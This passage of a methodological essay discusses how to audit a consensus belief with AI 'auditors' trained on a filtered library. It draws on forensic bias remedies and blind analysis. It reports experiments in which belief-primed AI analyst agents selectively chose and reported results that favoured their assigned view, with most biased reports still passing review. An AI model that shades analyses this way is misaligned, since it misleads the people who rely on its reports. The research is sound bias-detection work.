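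The number of designers needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose auditors from the second group endorse the false theory 10% of the time. If the believers' frames exclude the truth half the time, their auditors endorse the false theory 50% of the time, and by the standard formula about 17 designers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the believers' frames exclude the truth only 10% of the time, their auditors endorse the false theory 18% of the time, and the researchers would need about 290 designers per group for the same chance of detecting it. Even that smaller effect would matter, since it cuts the likelihood ratio of agreement from 9 to 5, so a small experiment that found no difference would not rule out an important effect.

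Training nearly 600 auditors would be affordable only with small models and a simple invented subject. A belief picked up in an afternoon may also shape a designer's choices less than one held since medical school. A historical mistake such as the acid theory would be more realistic, but today's designers already know about the bacterium. A time-cutoff model trained on the medical text of 1980 could perhaps replace them, but nobody knows whether it would choose as a doctor would have.

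### What happens when analysts start with opposite beliefs

One recent experiment comes fairly close to a planted-error test, but it varies the analyst's beliefs, not a filter designer's. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents four disputed questions, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. On each question, 20 agents received a paragraph stating one belief and 20 received one stating a rival belief. The agents all had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and picked one to report.

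On all four questions, the reported results leaned towards the agents' assigned beliefs. In the immigration data, agents with pro- and anti-immigration beliefs differed by 2 percentage points in their average estimate of how much welfare support changes when the immigrant share rises by one point. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare, the gap fell to 0.8 points. The truth was known here, as in a planted-error test, and the agents still found effects in the direction of their beliefs.

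The agents may have been role-playing, since each held its belief only because the prompt assigned it. The two sides got nearly the same answers in the first round, before the agents had seen any results. The gap grew as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they chose what to report. A designer who fixes the filter and the question before training anything is like an agent in the first round, so the experiment gives more reason to worry about designers who revise their choices after seeing a verdict. Designers who fix their choices early may still have an influence that the experiment couldn't detect, because both sides used the same underlying model, and any assumption built into it would have affected both equally.

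*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found a weaker effect of belief alone. In nearly 5,000 analyses by four language models on three datasets, telling the models that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible only modestly changed how often they supported it. Support differed far more, by 34 to 66 percentage points, between models told the hypothesis was implausible and models encouraged to hunt for a specification that supported it. These agents did not have to work through 100 models, which may be why their beliefs had less effect, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

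Human analysts actually hold their beliefs, but the evidence on how those beliefs affect their results is disputed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for social programmes. The organisers had first asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, Borjas and Breznau found that the effects reported by pro-immigration teams were 0.085 more positive than those reported by anti-immigration teams. The unadjusted averages were 0.014 and −0.019, respectively. Five choices, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow,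 accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted difference.

Only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration, and the teams' beliefs were not randomly assigned. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge both limits and call their evidence exploratory. Auspurg and Brüderl argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026) that a coding error effectively excluded four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis, and that correcting it makes the result statistically insignificant. Borjas and Breznau deny that there was an error and stand by their conclusions in their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026).

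Borjas and Breznau found a significant effect in 88% of 883 specifications, using a lenient threshold. According to the commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of their 84. Neither count settles the matter, because each depends on which specifications the researchers thought reasonable. The human data are weak support for the idea that designers' beliefs steer results, given the small unadjusted difference and the nine teams. Miao and colleagues' claim that their agents reproduced 72% of the human gap depends on these data, but their results for the agents alone do not.

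### Designers from opposed camps

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about a question design a study of it together. *How Scientist fool themselves* lists working with academic rivals as one way researchers are trying to remove bias from data analysis. In an audit, a defender and a critic of the consensus could each mark the documents they would remove, then agree on a question and how to interpret each possible answer. If they couldn't agree on the filter, the team could train a separate auditor on each version of the filtered documents.

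This could help with the filter, the question and the grading, since each side has a motive to notice assumptions that favour the other. Suppose two designers' frames each exclude the true answer half the time, and both auditors endorse the consensus. The invented team's confidence then rises from 0.8 to 0.888 if the frames always exclude the true answer in the same cases, or to 0.928 if they do so independently.

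This approach mostly takes time and patience, plus a second training run when the two sides can't agree. Finding the right opponent is harder. In 1980 the best-known rival to the acid theory was the theory that stress causes ulcers. A physiologist and a psychiatrist could have argued fiercely about the filter while both assumed that the stomach was sterile. The team needed a bacteriologist but had no reason to think bacteriologists were part of the dispute. Inviting people from neighbouring fields who have no opinion on the question might therefore work better than inviting the loudest critics.

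### Letting the auditor ask and grade

A team could also describe the subject in a sentence, such as "some patients develop ulcers of the stomach or duodenum", and let the auditor write the questions, answer them and say what evidence it wants. Letting it request experiments, as in the Einstein Test, would give it the most control, because it could obtain facts that its library lacks.

Questions are easy to write, but experiments can be expensive, so somebody has to decide which requests to fund. A gastroenterologist with a limited budget would probably have paid for another acid measurement before a silver stain. The team could commit in advance to funding, say, the auditor's first three feasible requests, whatever it thinks of them. It should also keep every question the auditor writes, because picking the sensible ones afterwards would reintroduce the designer's judgement.

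Giving the auditor more freedom also means its inherited assumptions can influence more of its choices. Miao and colleagues' agents diverged because each could use its previous results to choose what to try next. An auditor that has learned that nothing lives in the stomach may ask many intelligent questions about acid without asking about bacteria.

A team can remove the modern grader from training by having the filtered model act as its own judge, as Levine and colleagues hope to do with their period models. This is cheap to run, although a small model may be a poor judge. But the judge learned from the same library as the auditor, so the team shouldn't treat its approval as independent confirmation.

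### Who decides what the examiner sees

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how much a checker should know. A fingerprint examiner comparing a print from a crime scene with a suspect's print may also learn that the suspect has a criminal record. The psychologist Itiel Dror reports in *Biased and Biasing* (2025) that examiners see information about criminal history in over 40% of cases. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines found that confirmation bias influenced decisions.

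One remedy is linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone and writes down what it shows, and only then sees the suspect's print. In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) extended the approach to expert decisions in general. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) describe how laboratories can apply it, using criteria such as how objective, relevant and potentially biasing each piece of information is.

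An audit team could use the same sequence with its auditor, recording the first verdict, then showing the auditor the consensus and the best arguments for it, and asking again. This takes one more conversation and restores the supporting arguments that the filter removed. If the verdict changes, the team can read what led to the change. However, the first verdict still depends on the original frame, and the second may reflect a model's tendency to agree with whatever it has just read.

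Graders could work in sequence too, assessing how well the evidence supports an answer before they learn whether it matches the consensus. This requires graders from outside the field, because a gastroenterologist would recognise the acid theory immediately. Graders probably shouldn't see how confident the auditor is either. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants thought a face looked more like the culprit's when they believed the software had scored it as a closer match, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

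Forensic practice most resembles filter design when someone decides what the examiner may see. *Sequential Unmasking* gives this job to a case manager, who knows the case, chooses what to test and how, and shields the analyst from irrelevant information. But the case manager can pass on a bias through those choices. Dror describes investigators who hear that a suicide was a homicide and so fail to collect the evidence of suicide. A laboratory analyst who knows nothing about the homicide theory can examine the samples perfectly and still miss the evidence that the investigators didn't collect.

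Dror uses "bias cascade" for one bias that travels through several stages of a case, and "bias snowball" for bias that grows as each stage adds its own. He also points out that a court can count the same evidence twice. If a DNA examiner knows that an eyewitness picked out the suspect, the examiner's opinion partly repeats the eyewitness's. The court then hears the identification from the witness and again from the laboratory, where it looks like a scientific finding. Doctors would make the same mistake if they treated an auditor's agreement as new evidence when it came from their own assumption about the stomach.

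Dror's main remedy for cascades is compartmentalisation, which means having different people collect and analyse the evidence. In an audit, different people would write the filter, the question and the grading standard, and none would see the others' work until they had finished their own. This has few drawbacks beyond the need for extra staff and some confusion, and it stops one person's idea from spreading through every stage. But it doesn't repair a library that the first person filtered badly. Dror's article is a review without new data, so it is better evidence of how bias spreads than of how much these procedures reduce it.

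### Fixing the choices before seeing the verdict

Physicists use a related method called blind analysis. A computer alters the data by adding random noise, shifting all the values or scrambling the labels, so that the researchers can't tell whether a decision helps or hurts their hypothesis. They finish the analysis, then lift the blind and see the real result. Robert MacCoun, a social psychologist, told Stanford Law School that researchers may analyse the data further after that, but must report the extra work as "post-blind" and less credible (Stanford News, 2015). Researchers in some areas of particle physics and cosmology already consider the method essential, and MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) urged other fields to adopt it.

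Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that the method needs a data manager to blind the data and an analyst to plan the analysis. In an audit, an outsider could keep the verdict from the designers until they had settled the filter, the question and the grading standard. Meanwhile, the designers could test their procedure on the scurvy control. After seeing the ulcer verdict, they could still change the filter and retrain, but they would have to publish both verdicts and mark the second as post-blind. That would prevent them from quietly retraining the auditor until it agreed with them.

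Blinding targets the stage at which Miao and colleagues' agents went astray, because they diverged only after they began to see results. It also takes little effort. In a clinical trial, where a blinded team might miss a danger to patients, MacCoun says a separate, unblinded team can watch for problems. In an audit, an outsider could similarly check that the auditor's answers make sense without telling the auditor which theory the answers support.

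But blinding can't correct an assumption that designers would make regardless of the result. Palmer would have used the same stain even if someone had scrambled the labels on all 1,180 of his samples. Gastroenterologists who had never seen a verdict would still have kept his paper in the library.

### Publishing what was removed, and what was tried

Publishing the removed text lets critics look for documents that the designer should have kept, and the consciousness planners intend to publish theirs. Storage is cheap, although copyright may prevent a team from releasing whole journals. Critics also need the remaining text, because it still contains any assumption that nobody thought to remove. It is much larger than the removed text, and the people who search it may share the assumption.

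Publishing only the final version may hide a good deal of bias. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, 137 of the 160 reports passed another AI system's review for serious errors in method, even though the reports leaned towards opposite conclusions. Three experts with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them. Each analysis was defensible by itself, but the agents' choices of which analyses to try and which to keep were biased. An audit team should therefore publish the filters, questions and grading standards that it tried and dropped, along with the verdicts they produced.

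Miao and colleagues propose a way to detect such selection without a full record. They use AI agents to generate many reasonable analyses of the same data, then calculate the m-value, the probability that a reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Among the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the range.

An audit team could have agents write several hundred reasonable questions and grading standards, then check whether the team's own were unusually favourable to the consensus. Doing the same for filters would be far more expensive, because each filter requires a new model. The method also depends on what the agents consider reasonable. Agents trained on the medical text of 1980 would probably have written very few questions that left room for bacteria, so a question that excluded infection would have looked typical.
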